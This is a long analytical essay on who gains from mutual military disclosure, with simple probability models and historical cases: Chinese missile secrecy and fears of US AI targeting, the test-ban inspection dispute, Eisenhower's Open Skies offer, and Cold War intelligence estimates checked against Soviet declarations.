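The launcher example can include this difference. Let *u*(A) be the advantage A would get from acting on the right answer instead of the wrong one, and *u*(B) the same for B. With truthful declarations, A's expected gain is 0.10 × *u*(A) and B's is 0.40 × *u*(B), so A gains more than B if *u*(A) is more than four times *u*(B). If it is ten times *u*(B), A gains two and a half times as much as B, even though A learned only a quarter as much.

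The threshold depends on how good each side's intelligence was before disclosure. If both declarations are truthful, it is B's chance of error divided by A's.

| A's intelligence is right | B's intelligence is right | Declarations | A gains more if it can exploit a correct answer better than B by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Truthful | 1 |
| 90% | 80% | Truthful | 2 |
| 90% | 60% | Truthful | 4 |
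| 90% | 60% | Half of the larger forces lie | 6 |
| 99% | 60% | Truthful | 40 |

Dishonesty raises the threshold because A was already catching some of the lies with its better intelligence. If A is right 99% of the time, it has so little left to learn that even a large military advantage may not make the exchange worthwhile for it. This is a problem for the Chinese argument, because the better American satellites are at observing something, the less China loses by declaring it.

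However, counting every avoided error as equally useful may understate the danger to a weak nuclear power. Suppose B has 20 missiles, and A has a 90% chance of having located each one and can destroy any it has located. On average, A has missed only two missiles, but the probability that it has found all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attack would therefore leave B with at least one missile about 88% of the time, so A would have to expect retaliation. If B discloses all its positions, A learns only two new locations on average, but its chance of destroying every missile rises from about 12% to 100%.

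B gets A's list in return. If A has 400 missiles and B had already located 60% of them, B learns 160 new positions. These are of little use to B, because it has only 20 missiles with one warhead each. It could hit at most 20 of A's missiles, and it already knew where 240 were. B is much worse off after the exchange, even though it learned 80 times as many positions as A did.

This depends on the missiles staying where B said they were. Truck-mounted launchers can move, so a list of last month's positions would be far less dangerous than a current one. The total number of missiles is also less sensitive than the list, though not harmless. If B declares 20 missiles and A has found only 18, A knows that it has missed two and has a reason to hold back. But if A has found all 20, it learns from the declaration that it can stop looking.

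### Chinese missiles and American AI

Chinese nuclear strategy has long been close to B's position. China's deterrent depends on enough missiles surviving a first strike to hit back, and missiles on trucks or submarines survive by not being found. Chinese officials deflect questions about numbers, so outsiders have to estimate. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) put the total at about 600 warheads in July. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a more recent figure of 620, from the Federation of American Scientists.

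Chris Buckley, chief China correspondent of the *New York Times*, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies for an investigation published on 23 November, which Stanciuc summarises. He found military researchers worried that AI would help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (Noude, 2026) reports that some of them doubt the arsenal would survive an AI-guided American attack. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could cut the time for a nuclear decision from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

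Decision speed matters because a mobile missile's known position is useful only until the missile moves. A launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 15 to 30 kilometres in the 15 to 30 minutes a decision traditionally takes, but only 1.5 kilometres in 90 seconds. The attacking missile would still need up to half an hour to arrive from the American mainland, so a faster decision alone is not enough to hit the launcher. It would help most if American weapons were already close by or if sensors could keep tracking the target.

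Better AI also has two opposite effects on the case for secrecy. It makes a given fact more useful to the Americans, which raises *u*(A) and strengthens the Chinese objection to disclosing anything. But it may also let them find the missiles without Chinese help, in which case secrecy would protect less and a declaration would add less to what they already know. The Chinese physicist Liu Gongliang, who advised his country's negotiators on the nuclear test ban, described this second effect long before the current AI boom. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, he observed that governments accept verification once the benefits of volunteering information outweigh the burden of protecting increasingly fragile secrets.

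It is hard to say whether the United States has passed the fourfold threshold. It has around 1,800 deployed warheads, about three times China's total, and Stanciuc reports that China is widely expected to have about 1,000 by 2030. But the warhead ratio is a crude measure of the ability to exploit information. Accurate conventional weapons could also destroy some launchers, and missile defences could stop a few surviving missiles more easily than a full attack. But China's roughly 320 launch silos in its northern deserts don't depend on concealment as trucks do. If only some of them hold missiles, an attacker who can't tell which must aim at them all.

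The studies deserve some caution, because military researchers everywhere have reasons to emphasise threats and these researchers may know little about what American AI can do. Their fears, even if exaggerated, still affect whether China will agree to disclosure. A Chinese negotiator who believes that American software can combine a missile's declared garrison with satellite images and radio intercepts will be reluctant to declare the garrison.

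### The test-ban dispute over national intelligence

China made a related objection in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty negotiations, held in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. The negotiators planned a worldwide network of sensors, and all members would be entitled to the data. If something looked like a nuclear explosion, a member could ask for an inspection of the site. The negotiators disagreed about whether a member could base its request on intelligence from its own satellites and other NTM.

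The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) explains why China, Pakistan and several non-aligned countries opposed letting states use their own intelligence to demand inspections. Only a few states had such intelligence, and others could not check it. Accepting it might also give legal standing to espionage techniques in which Western countries led. Sha Zukang, the Chinese ambassador, said that it would put most members in "an extremely unequal position". The United States could have used its satellites to demand a visit to a Chinese military site, while China would have had much less chance of doing the same in Nevada. The American lead in intelligence would then have given the United States more access to its rival's sites, and with it a chance to learn still more.

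China wanted to strengthen the shared system instead. Until the end of the talks, China and Pakistan wanted the network to have its own satellites and sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. The idea resembled the satellite agency that France proposed in 1978, and it met a similar response. The United States and Russia objected to the cost and to the skill needed to interpret the images, and most other countries were unwilling to pay.

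The Americans also had a good argument for keeping NTM. A government planning a secret test could study the public network, work out how small an explosion would escape detection, and design the test accordingly. It couldn't do this for sensors whose performance it didn't know. The Americans had a domestic reason too, because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had let it be known that without clear permission to use NTM, they would not certify to the Senate that the treaty was verifiable. American negotiators called the issue a "treaty breaker".

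By June 1996 China had softened its position. According to the United Nations' *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1996), China held that inspections should be based primarily on data from the shared system, and that NTM might have a supplementary role if the national data were technical and verifiable. China remained "categorically against" inspections triggered by human intelligence, meaning spies and informants.

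The treaty's final text allowed members to use any relevant technical information obtained in line with international law, including information from national technical means (NTM). China accepted this and focused on how many votes an inspection would need. Washington had first wanted inspections to go ahead unless a majority of the 51-member Executive Council voted to stop them. The chairman's draft required a majority in favour, or 26 votes. China argued that an inspection was a matter of substance and needed two-thirds, or 34 votes. The negotiators settled on 30. Zou Yunhua's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* describes the possible abuse of inspections as one of two issues on which China held out most firmly late in the talks.

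Under this compromise, a state with superior satellites can use the evidence they collect, but it has to persuade 29 other council members that the evidence is genuine. Data from the shared network would probably persuade them more easily, because they could examine it themselves. The treaty has not entered into force, so nobody has tried the procedure.

China was slow to contribute to the shared system it had preferred. Some time after North Korea's third nuclear test, in 2013, the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, reported that 10 of the 11 stations it listed in China would soon be in place, but that none was yet connected to its data centre because of "technical and other issues". The Global Times (2025) reported that China had begun certifying two auxiliary seismic stations that October. Such long delays make it harder to see China's position purely as a request for equal access,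 since the stations would also have given other countries a better record of events in China. Still, Chinese diplomats continue to favour multilateral arrangements. In 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported creating an expert group on nuclear disarmament verification under the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the test ban.

### Whether a stronger China has become more open

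If weakness justifies secrecy, a country has more reason to be open as it grows stronger. Kardon noticed this in 2010 and thought that Chinese attitudes were starting to change for that reason. The national-day parade of October 2009 had included 52 new weapons systems, and the defence ministry called the parade a move towards greater transparency. In January 2010 China publicised a missile interceptor test. That July the *Global Times* ran an editorial headlined "Transparent drills add edge to deterrence". Chinese writers had previously associated that argument with bullying by stronger countries.

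Kardon described much of what China disclosed as pageantry. Foreign experts could see new missiles on parade but could not tell whether the PLA could use them well. Li Daguang, a Chinese military academic, made the same complaint: "Parades are not actual war". Kardon suspected that Chinese forces weren't yet good enough for the PLA to risk showing more.

More systematic measurements from the time also suggest slow progress. In *Assessing Chinese Military Transparency*, Kiselycznyk and Saunders (2010) rated six Chinese defence white papers, for 1998 to 2008, in 19 categories and found a modest increase in openness. China's 2008 paper disclosed about as much as those of India and most South-East Asian countries, and a good deal less than Japan's and South Korea's. They considered Japan, South Korea, India and Australia the fairer comparison for a country with China's growing power.

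Progress after that is hard to find. In 2014 the United States briefed Chinese officials on its cyber doctrine, but China did not reciprocate (*PLA tries its hand at transparency*, The Strategist, 2014). IGCC, a University of California research institute, publishes a Defense Transparency Index for the powers involved in Northeast Asia. Between the 2015–16 and 2018–19 editions, China's score fell and the American score fell by 17.6%. The institute attributes the American decline to the Trump administration's decision not to publish its full National Defense Strategy and to tighter limits on the press. Fang and Reidy (2023), in *Defense Transparency Stable Among Northeast Asia Powers (For Now)*, report only a marginal further decline across the region in 2021–22.

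China became much stronger without becoming much more open, and the strongest country in the index became less open, so strength is evidently not the only influence on openness. A defender of the theory could reply that China is still weak in the survival of its missiles, and that it openly displays the weapons it is proud of. That fits the facts, but it also makes the theory hard to disprove, because any remaining secret can count as evidence of a remaining weakness. A better test will come as the arsenal grows. An attacker gains much less from learning that China has 1,000 warheads than it would have gained from learning that China had 100. If China has 1,000 and still won't give a total, weakness will be a less convincing explanation for its secrecy.

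### The cost of being overestimated

Secrecy also affects what other countries build. If country A can't tell whether country B has 100 launchers or 300, it will probably prepare for 300. If the true number is 100, B then faces forces built for an enemy with three times as many launchers. Kiselycznyk and Saunders describe this as part of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself lead others to feel less safe and arm in response. Mistaken beliefs about that state's capabilities or intentions make the reaction worse.

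Many people in Washington think China's current nuclear build-up abandons its old policy of keeping a minimum deterrent and aims for rapid parity with the United States. Drawing on Chinese sources, Zhang argues that the force has always followed the leadership's judgement about who the main adversary is, and that the adversary has changed. If Zhang is right, Washington may be arming against an ambition that China doesn't have. If Zhang is wrong, China's public statements of intention have been of little use to anyone. Satellites can count the silos but can't settle which interpretation is correct.

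Neighbours that a weak state had no wish to frighten may also overestimate it. The Union of Concerned Scientists suggested that ambiguity might help China against the United States but damage its relations in Asia. The Diplomat's *Why Opacity Is Asia's Biggest Military Threat* (2015) warned that the lack of transparency across the region increased the risk of conflict "virtually everywhere". The South China Morning Post reported that Richard Marles, the Australian defence minister, had asked China at a conference in Singapore for more military transparency.

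Defenders of Zhuge Liang's empty fortress strategy could answer that it is meant to make the enemy overestimate the defender. But an overestimate that discourages an attack this year can also lead the enemy to bring a larger army next year. Which effect matters more depends on how close the two sides are to war and how quickly the stronger one can build up its forces. *Military Transparency Is Overrated* also defends secrecy, arguing that Washington distrusts Beijing so much that even complete openness would not reassure it. That may be true of statements about intentions, but it is less persuasive about a declared warhead total, which American satellites could partly check. Such a total would also give an attacker relatively little help if it left out the warheads' locations.

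## The argument that openness, not strength, decides who gains

The first two arguments are about differences in strength at the time of an exchange, such as one government having better satellites or more missiles. A third is about how much each side had already made public. An open society already publishes a lot of information through its newspapers, budgets, legislative hearings and company announcements. It gives up little in a formal exchange, because its rival could already read much of what it would hand over, while the closed side has to reveal something new. If that is right, the open side should usually welcome an equal exchange, whether it is the stronger or the weaker of the two.

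The argument from openness also depends on how much each side would learn beyond what it already knows, but it considers what rivals learn from newspapers rather than satellites, so it can identify a different loser. Critics of the Open Skies Treaty said the United States had little to gain because it already knew a lot about Russia. In 1955 President Eisenhower reasoned that the United States had little to lose because the Soviet Union already knew a lot about it.

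### Eisenhower's offer at Geneva

In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, delivered at a summit with the Soviet, British and French leaders on 21 July 1955, Eisenhower (1955) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments". Each would then let the other photograph its territory from the air without limit and take the pictures home to study. In *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, John Foster Dulles (1955) explained that the photographs would verify the blueprints and reveal later changes. The 1992 Treaty on Open Skies revived the idea of observation flights without the exchange of blueprints.

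Eisenhower confirmed a week later that the offer excluded nuclear weapon designs, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). The offer also initially left out bases in other countries, but American negotiators added them in August. Eisenhower admitted that nobody had found a way to be certain how much a government spent on arms or whether it had eliminated its nuclear weapons.

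### What Moscow and Washington already knew

Over breakfast the day before, Eisenhower had told the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, why the United States would give up so little by making the offer. He said the Russians knew where the American installations were and what they were, because there was no Iron Curtain on the American side. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President’s Breakfast* (1955) records his example, the Smyth report, the US government's 1945 public account of its atomic bomb project. Eisenhower said it included a complete map of Hanford, where the United States made plutonium, "a perfect bomber's map". When Dulles worried about Soviet aircraft watching war games, Eisenhower replied that he would just as soon let them watch.

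Anyone who wanted a more recent picture could hire a private plane. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) estimated that 99% of American territory could be photographed this way without much risk. It said the Russians had certainly done so long before, but offered no evidence.

American knowledge of the Soviet Union was much worse. In November 1954 the Intelligence Advisory Committee (1954), which brought together the heads of the main American intelligence services, warned of "serious gaps". Its members were particularly unsure whether the Soviet Union could launch a nuclear attack on the United States, and whether they would notice preparations for one. They considered aerial photography the most practical way to learn more. But reconnaissance aircraft risked being shot down if they flew far past the Soviet border, and balloons carrying cameras drifted with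 the wind.

The United States was therefore the stronger side and the worse informed. If it were the badly informed side in the launcher example, truthful declarations would remove a 40% chance of error for the Americans and a 10% chance for the Soviets. In the Chinese argument, China has more to learn from disclosure, but American military strength works against that advantage. In 1955 the United States was stronger and also had more to learn. If it could also exploit a correct answer ten times as well as the Soviets could, it would gain forty times as much from the exchange. These figures are invented, but they show why the offer looked so different from Moscow.

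### Why Khrushchev called it spying

The American ambassador in Moscow, Charles Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, described Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's reaction to the plan as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the plan would merely let each country's intelligence service confirm the fragments it already had, and would leave armaments as they were. Eisenhower reminded Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, how valuable good aerial photographs of enemy positions would have been to him during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said that this was true in time of war. Eisenhower's comparison was awkward because armies want such photographs mainly so that they can attack.

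Khrushchev was at least partly right about the spying. In August, the American committee that had reported the gaps began defining the intelligence it would need from exchanges and mutual inspection, according to a paper released by the CIA (1955). In another paper, filed with the CIA's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms* (1955), the committee expected inspection to eventually provide "essential information on Soviet developments and capabilities". But warning of a surprise attack requires much of the same information that spies seek, so these plans don't prove that the stated purpose was false.

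The historian Marc Trachtenberg is more sceptical. In *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower*, he quotes Eisenhower as saying that the flights "would undoubtedly benefit us more than the Russians", since Washington had so little information about Soviet bases. Trachtenberg argues that American officials assumed Moscow would probably refuse. The flights might not have prevented a surprise attack. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, said he could launch one against Russia however many flights there were. If so, the Soviet Union would have revealed the locations of its bases in return for very little reassurance.

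The records from the time don't settle whether Eisenhower expected a refusal, and his offer could have been lopsided even if it was sincere. He told Khrushchev to "take me up on my proposal", and said he would accept the Soviet inspection plan, with observers on the ground at ports, railway junctions and airfields, if Moscow accepted his. Dulles urged his colleagues not to treat the idea as a propaganda stunt. The diplomat Livingston Merchant recalled, in an account in the State Department's *July 20, 1955*, that the military didn't object when the delegation discussed the idea the evening before the speech, with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the room.

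Khrushchev may also have feared that the West might be tempted to strike if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was, a reason he couldn't give the Americans. His son Sergei Khrushchev (2025) describes this fear in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*, writing that the Soviet secret was that "they had nothing to hide". His recollection was published long afterwards and makes his father look prudent, but it fits Soviet officials' complaint later in 1955 that the flights would help the US Air Force identify targets. Chinese officers made almost exactly the same argument half a century later.

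The founding case for the openness argument can't show that openness matters more than strength, because the United States was more open, stronger and worse informed, and all three arguments predict that it would gain more.

### The price of an unequal exchange

Moscow's position also hardened into a demand for concessions. In 1956, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Soviet negotiators would not discuss aerial inspection until Washington agreed to limit its armed forces to 1.5 million men. That limit would have forced the United States to abandon its overseas bases or severely cut the forces there. The magazine attributes the size of the demand partly to how much prestige Eisenhower had attached to the flights.

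An information imbalance alone need not prevent an agreement, because the side that will learn less can ask for something else in return. The difficulty in 1956 was finding a concession that both sides valued. In a letter to the Soviet premier (*Letter to Nikolai Bulganin*, Eisenhower, 1956), Eisenhower offered to add the Soviet ground teams to his flights, cover forces stationed abroad, and work towards ending the production of nuclear material for weapons. Trachtenberg points out that American officials knew a production halt would lock in their own nuclear lead. That part of the offer would therefore have compensated Moscow for one American advantage by giving the United States another.

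In a smaller exchange that summer, General Nathan Twining spent a week visiting Soviet air bases and factories. According to his *Report From the Chief of Staff of the United States Air Force*, his hosts seemed to think they were being generous, but they told him much less than they could openly find out about the American air force. They let him closely inspect only equipment that was unimportant or that they had reason to think the Americans already understood, such as their version of a British jet engine. He met "a blank wall" on bomber production, missiles and the location of forces.

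A closed state that can choose what to show therefore doesn't have to reveal anything new, even if both sides make the same number of visits. Twining also thought that Soviet officers would gain "useful knowledge of air techniques and equipment" by visiting the United States, so American openness had not already revealed everything. He wanted further visits managed so that American knowledge of Soviet air power caught up with Soviet knowledge of American air power, which could require one side to show more than the other.

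### How spy planes and satellites changed the balance

Twining's report reached Eisenhower on 5 July 1956. The day before, an American U-2 had made its first flight over the Soviet Union, too high for Soviet fighters or missiles to reach. After a few more flights that month, Eisenhower personally approved fewer than twenty over the next four years, according to American Heritage. The Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. In a speech excerpted in the WPA Film Library's *Speeches of Eisenhower*, he defended the flights by blaming a Soviet "fetish of secrecy and concealment", and said he would have preferred to get the information through open societies and his 1955 plan.

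That August an American satellite returned its first film of Soviet territory. Eisenhower had already accepted that Soviet satellites could cross the United States, despite the misgivings of senior officers. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, attributes this to the same reasoning as his Geneva offer, which was that the United States had more to gain than to lose from mutual observation because the Soviet Union was closed. Unlike that offer, satellite observation didn't require Soviet agreement.

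American society was about as open in 1970 as in 1955, but Washington by then had regular satellite pictures of Soviet bases, so it would have learned much less from Soviet blueprints. The United States had gone from being the worse-informed side towards being the better-informed one on anything a satellite could photograph. Openness affects who gains from disclosure by changing what each side already knows, and a new instrument can reverse who gains even if neither society changes.

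In 2016 the Stimson Center still described mutual transparency as "a net plus for open societies when dealing with authoritarian leaders". But it also quoted Admiral Haney, whose testimony to Congress had been cautious, calling the Open Skies Treaty "a critical component of Russia's intelligence collection capability". If he was right, Russia was still learning things from the treaty that it couldn't get from sixty years of American newspapers. The Stimson Center gave the usual reply that commercial satellite images are sharper, but those satellites can photograph closed countries too, so the reply doesn't show that open societies gain more.

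### The American complaint about China

American complaints about Chinese military secrecy often resemble Twining's. The United States publishes budgets and holds public hearings that China can follow, and Chinese officials then describe their own modest disclosures as a concession. Much of the evidence comes from comparing defence white papers, in which governments explain their military policy and forces.

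*Chinese Military Transparency* (Saunders and Rustici, 2011) applied Kiselycznyk and Saunders's 19-category ratings to China's 2010 defense white paper. The white paper scored lower than the 2008 edition and gave less information than those of other major powers in the region. It gave no information about specific weapons or nuclear forces. These ratings are fifteen years old, so they describe the history of the complaint about Chinese secrecy better than China's openness today.

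The ratings also measure only part of what is needed to support the openness argument. The method excludes information in other government documents, newspapers, court records and company reports. A country could score well by publishing one detailed white paper while otherwise staying closed, or score badly even if its parliament published everything a foreign analyst wanted. The ratings support the claim that China officially disclosed little, but they don't show how much either side already knew about the other.

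China was never completely closed either. *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2023) described how Beijing cut off overseas access to Chinese data sources after American think-tank reports, in the words of the *Wall Street Journal*, "rattled China's leadership". Outsiders had evidently been learning something useful, and a government can close such sources without breaking any agreement.

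Chinese officials also have some reason to distrust American appeals for openness. James Marquardt, a political scientist, argues that Washington routinely uses calls for military transparency to discipline its rivals. The openness argument gives this suspicion some support, because if the open side gives up almost nothing in an equal exchange, then proposing one amounts to asking the closed side for a concession, whatever the proposal's other merits.

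### What an open society can still hide

A country can also be more open about some subjects than others. The American company Lockheed built the U-2 in secret, and even Bohlen knew about the project only in general terms. A Soviet analyst with the map of Hanford could find the plutonium works, but not the war plans. Budgets can show how many bombers a country is buying, but not when its president would use them. According to Trachtenberg, American defence policy rested on the premise that the United States might have to strike first with nuclear weapons.

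Public statements can even mislead a careful reader about what a government is willing to do. In 1952 the United States proposed limiting its own, Soviet and Chinese forces to between 1 and 1.5 million men each. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, American officials made the offer confidently because they thought the Communist governments would never agree. When Moscow accepted the 1.5 million figure in May 1955, Washington shelved the proposal.

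The amount of published material also makes it hard to tell which weapons are real. Suppose a country's press discusses 200 planned weapons, of which 20 will enter service and 180 will not, and a rival's analysts judge each one correctly 80% of the time. They will identify 16 of the 20 real weapons but also pick 36 of the others, so fewer than a third of the 52 weapons on their list will be real. They would therefore learn a great deal from a truthful official list of the 20, even though every weapon on it had already appeared in the press.

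### Promises that only one side can check

Openness may also make it easier for a rival to see whether a state keeps its word. To exceed a missile limit secretly, an American president would need money from Congress and silence from thousands of officials and contractors. Critics of agreements see this as a disadvantage, because a closed rival can cheat with less risk of exposure. The Joint Chiefs objected more broadly under Eisenhower. In a memorandum in the State Department archive, they wrote that, given past Soviet conduct, it was "most unrealistic" to expect any disarmament agreement that would not seriously disadvantage the United States.

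The launcher example shows how much the closed side would have to cheat to reverse the result. Suppose the open side always tells the truth. The closed side tells the truth when its force is small, but sometimes declares 100 launchers when it has 300. Before the exchange, the open side is right about its rival's force 60% of the time and the closed side 90%, as in 1955.

| How often the closed side disguises a large force | Reduction in the open side's chance of error | Reduction in the closed side's chance of error |
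|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 points | 10 points |
| 50% of the time | 15 points | 10 points |
| 60% of the time | 10 points | 10 points |
| 80% of the time | 4 points | 10 points |
| Always | 0 points | 10 points |

The open side learns more as long as the closed side disguises a large force less than about 60% of the time. Above that rate, the closed side learns more, as the critics correctly argue. Eisenhower's plan was meant to prevent this by pairing the blueprints with aerial photographs. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, objected in August 1955 that both countries were so vast that "one can conceal anything" in them. He meant this as a reason to reject the flights, but it was also a good reason not to rely on the blueprints alone.

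The critics tend to leave out how the open side benefits when its rival can see it keeping to a limit. The closed side then has less reason to arm against it, so the open side faces a smaller threat, even if it remains unsure exactly how small.

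## How much satellites and signals had missed: estimates checked against later evidence

The American critics of Open Skies assumed that Washington already knew most of what Russia could show it. Enough evidence is now public to check assumptions like this. Moscow eventually declared forces that American analysts had been estimating from satellite images and intercepted signals, defectors described programmes that neither the images nor the signals had revealed, and agencies have declassified some of their old estimates.

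### Launchers in the strategic arms talks

In the talks that led to the 1972 agreements, the Soviet delegation supplied no official figures for Soviet missiles, so Washington used its own. The CIA estimate *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*, released in 2022, put the Soviet force on 1 October 1972 at 1,527 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and 516 for missiles on submarines.

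Moscow first gave official totals for the next agreement, SALT II, which the two countries signed in June 1979. The treaty came with an agreed data base of both sides' forces as of 1 November 1978, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Of these, for missiles with several separately aimed warheads | 550 | 576 |
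| Launchers for missiles on submarines | 656 | 950 |
| Of these, for missiles with several separately aimed warheads | 496 | 128 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |

Between 1972 and 1978 the Soviet Union retired old land-based launchers and built new submarines, as the 1972 agreement allowed, so the difference between the two years' figures doesn't measure an error. Better evidence comes from a letter that Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican who opposed most arms control, wrote to President Reagan in October 1985 about what he saw as a pro-Soviet bias in the CIA. The letter, in a file the agency released as *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), cites reports that the CIA continued to deny any Soviet deception over the SALT II data base. It gives no numbers, but the Soviet figures were probably close to the CIA's, because the agency would have had little reason to defend them otherwise.

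This was about the easiest test available, because the negotiators had again set limits mostly on things that satellites could count. The data base gave no figures for missiles in storage.

Analysts were less reliable on what the missiles could do. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) found that estimates had improved since 1970, but that earlier ones had been wrong, some too high and others too low. The best-known error was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles. Analysts later knew about the SS-19 and the SS-N-8, but both missiles still surprised them. The Soviet Union fitted the SS-19 into a slightly enlarged silo built for a much smaller missile, which got round an American safeguard against replacing light missiles with heavy ones. The SS-N-8, a submarine missile,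 flew further than Washington had expected. American negotiators had let the Soviet Union have more submarines partly because of its geographical disadvantage, and the longer range reduced that disadvantage.

The SS-19 was again a problem for American intelligence in the 1980s, when agencies lowered their estimate of the threat it posed to American silos. According to *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat*, a press report in the CIA's files, the agencies generally relied on the same observations of missile tests but interpreted them differently. A former national security official said the change "shakes my confidence in our ability to know what the Soviets are doing".

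### Stored missiles and the 1987 treaty

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles was a harder test because it covered missiles in storage as well as those at operating bases. A few weeks before the signing, the House Intelligence Committee warned that this would be a problem. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns*, the committee had "strong confidence" in American monitoring of deployed long-range missiles, even mobile ones, but much less in monitoring of undeployed missiles, chemical weapons, nuclear testing and conventional forces.

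American officials then believed the Soviet Union had 441 deployed SS-20s, mobile missiles with three warheads each, as well as about 110 older SS-4s and about 140 launchers for shorter-range missiles. Allowing for spares and reloads, they expected at least 2,000 warheads, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Warheads Data Incomplete, U.S. Feels* (1987) reported. Moscow told them it would eliminate more than 2,900, about 45% above that minimum. Some officials guessed that the difference was made up of extra reloads and spares, and old missiles that the Soviet Union had withdrawn but not destroyed.

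The full Soviet declaration, which FAS has online, supports their guess. It lists 826 intermediate-range and 926 shorter-range missiles. Of these 1,752 missiles, 895, or just over half, were not deployed.

| | American figure before the declaration | Soviet declaration or later destruction |
|---|---|---|
| SS-20s at operating bases | 441 | 405 declared |
| All SS-20s | About 1,000 (DIA); lower and closer to 650 (CIA) | 650 declared, 654 destroyed |
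| SS-12s | 110 to 120 | 132 launchers and 718 missiles destroyed |
| SS-23s | 20 | 106 launchers and 239 missiles destroyed |
| All warheads | At least 2,000 | More than 2,900 declared |

The count of deployed SS-20s was only 9% too high, and some of the excess may not have been an error. A State Department official had announced the same total two years earlier (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet SS-20 Force Not Cut, U.S. Asserts*), and a few launchers could have moved into storage or training by the date of the declaration. The SS-20 was mobile, but the declaration shows that a typical base had nine launchers and nine fixed structures to house them, so analysts could recognise the base even when a launcher was out of sight.

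Helms used the dispute over missiles in storage to try to stop ratification. Sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Arms Pact Defenders Fire Back at Helms* said the DIA believed the Soviet Union had about 1,000 SS-20s, while the CIA's estimates were consistently closer to the declared 650. Helms said the DIA data allowed for up to 300 more than the declaration, according to Belcher (1988), in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms adviser, answered that the Soviet data were "on the whole, within the bounds of our intelligence estimates". This offered limited reassurance, because the two agencies' estimates differed by hundreds of missiles. The CIA still withholds many pages of its file on SS-20 production, so the agencies' figures are known only from press accounts like these.

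The later evidence favours the CIA. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) gives the number of SS-20s destroyed as 654. An official American compliance report issued in March 1993, after the Soviet collapse, listed six treaty violations and one probable violation, none of them a hidden stock of SS-20s. If no such stock existed, the DIA's total was about 50% too high. Its estimate of stored missiles was then proportionally further off, because a total of 1,000 implies about 560 missiles beyond the 441 deployed, while the declaration implies 245.

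The DIA's estimate may have been closer to a worst case than a best guess. The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a study of American analysis of the Soviet Union, describes estimates of Soviet forces as partly "worst case" judgements. An agency that expects blame for missing a real missile, but little for counting one that doesn't exist, will tend to estimate high. A declaration can still help such an agency by giving it a specific figure to check and perhaps a reason to lower its estimate.

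Estimates for the shorter-range missiles, by contrast, were too low. The Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*, published when the leaders met to sign the treaty, listed 110 to 120 SS-12s and 20 SS-23s. The SS-12 figure was nearly right if it counted launchers, but the Soviet Union had more than five missiles for each launcher. The SS-23 figure was too low by a factor of five even as a count of launchers. That missile had entered service only in 1985, so the figure may have been out of date.

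Another 72 SS-23s were missing from both the American estimates and the Soviet declaration. The Soviet Union had transferred them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty entered into force. Washington learned of them in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its own. By then the United States had had the wrong total for more than two years, despite its excellent satellites and an official Soviet list. Hafemeister notes that American negotiators had never asked about such arrangements, partly because they didn't want to discuss similar missiles that West Germany owned and operated jointly with the United States. Washington later accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith.

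### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A missile is recognisable once someone opens the shed where it is kept, but a plant that grows bacteria for weapons can look much like one that grows them for vaccines, both in satellite images and from the factory floor.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. Soon afterwards it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that secretly worked on weapons. In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. Moscow blamed infected meat, but American officials suspected an accident at the laboratory. In January 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive programme in breach of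 the convention.

Washington was therefore right that a programme existed, but it had a poor idea of its size. Much of what it later learned came from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a large network of laboratories and plants behind the civilian front. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992. By his account, the whole programme had employed tens of thousands of people. Also in 1992, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

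The gap is hard to express as a percentage because the American accusations were mainly about whether the programme existed. But missing most of an organisation of that size is a different kind of error from miscounting SS-20s by 9%. Site visits didn't settle everything either. When American and British experts went to several Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts still told them that the work was defensive.

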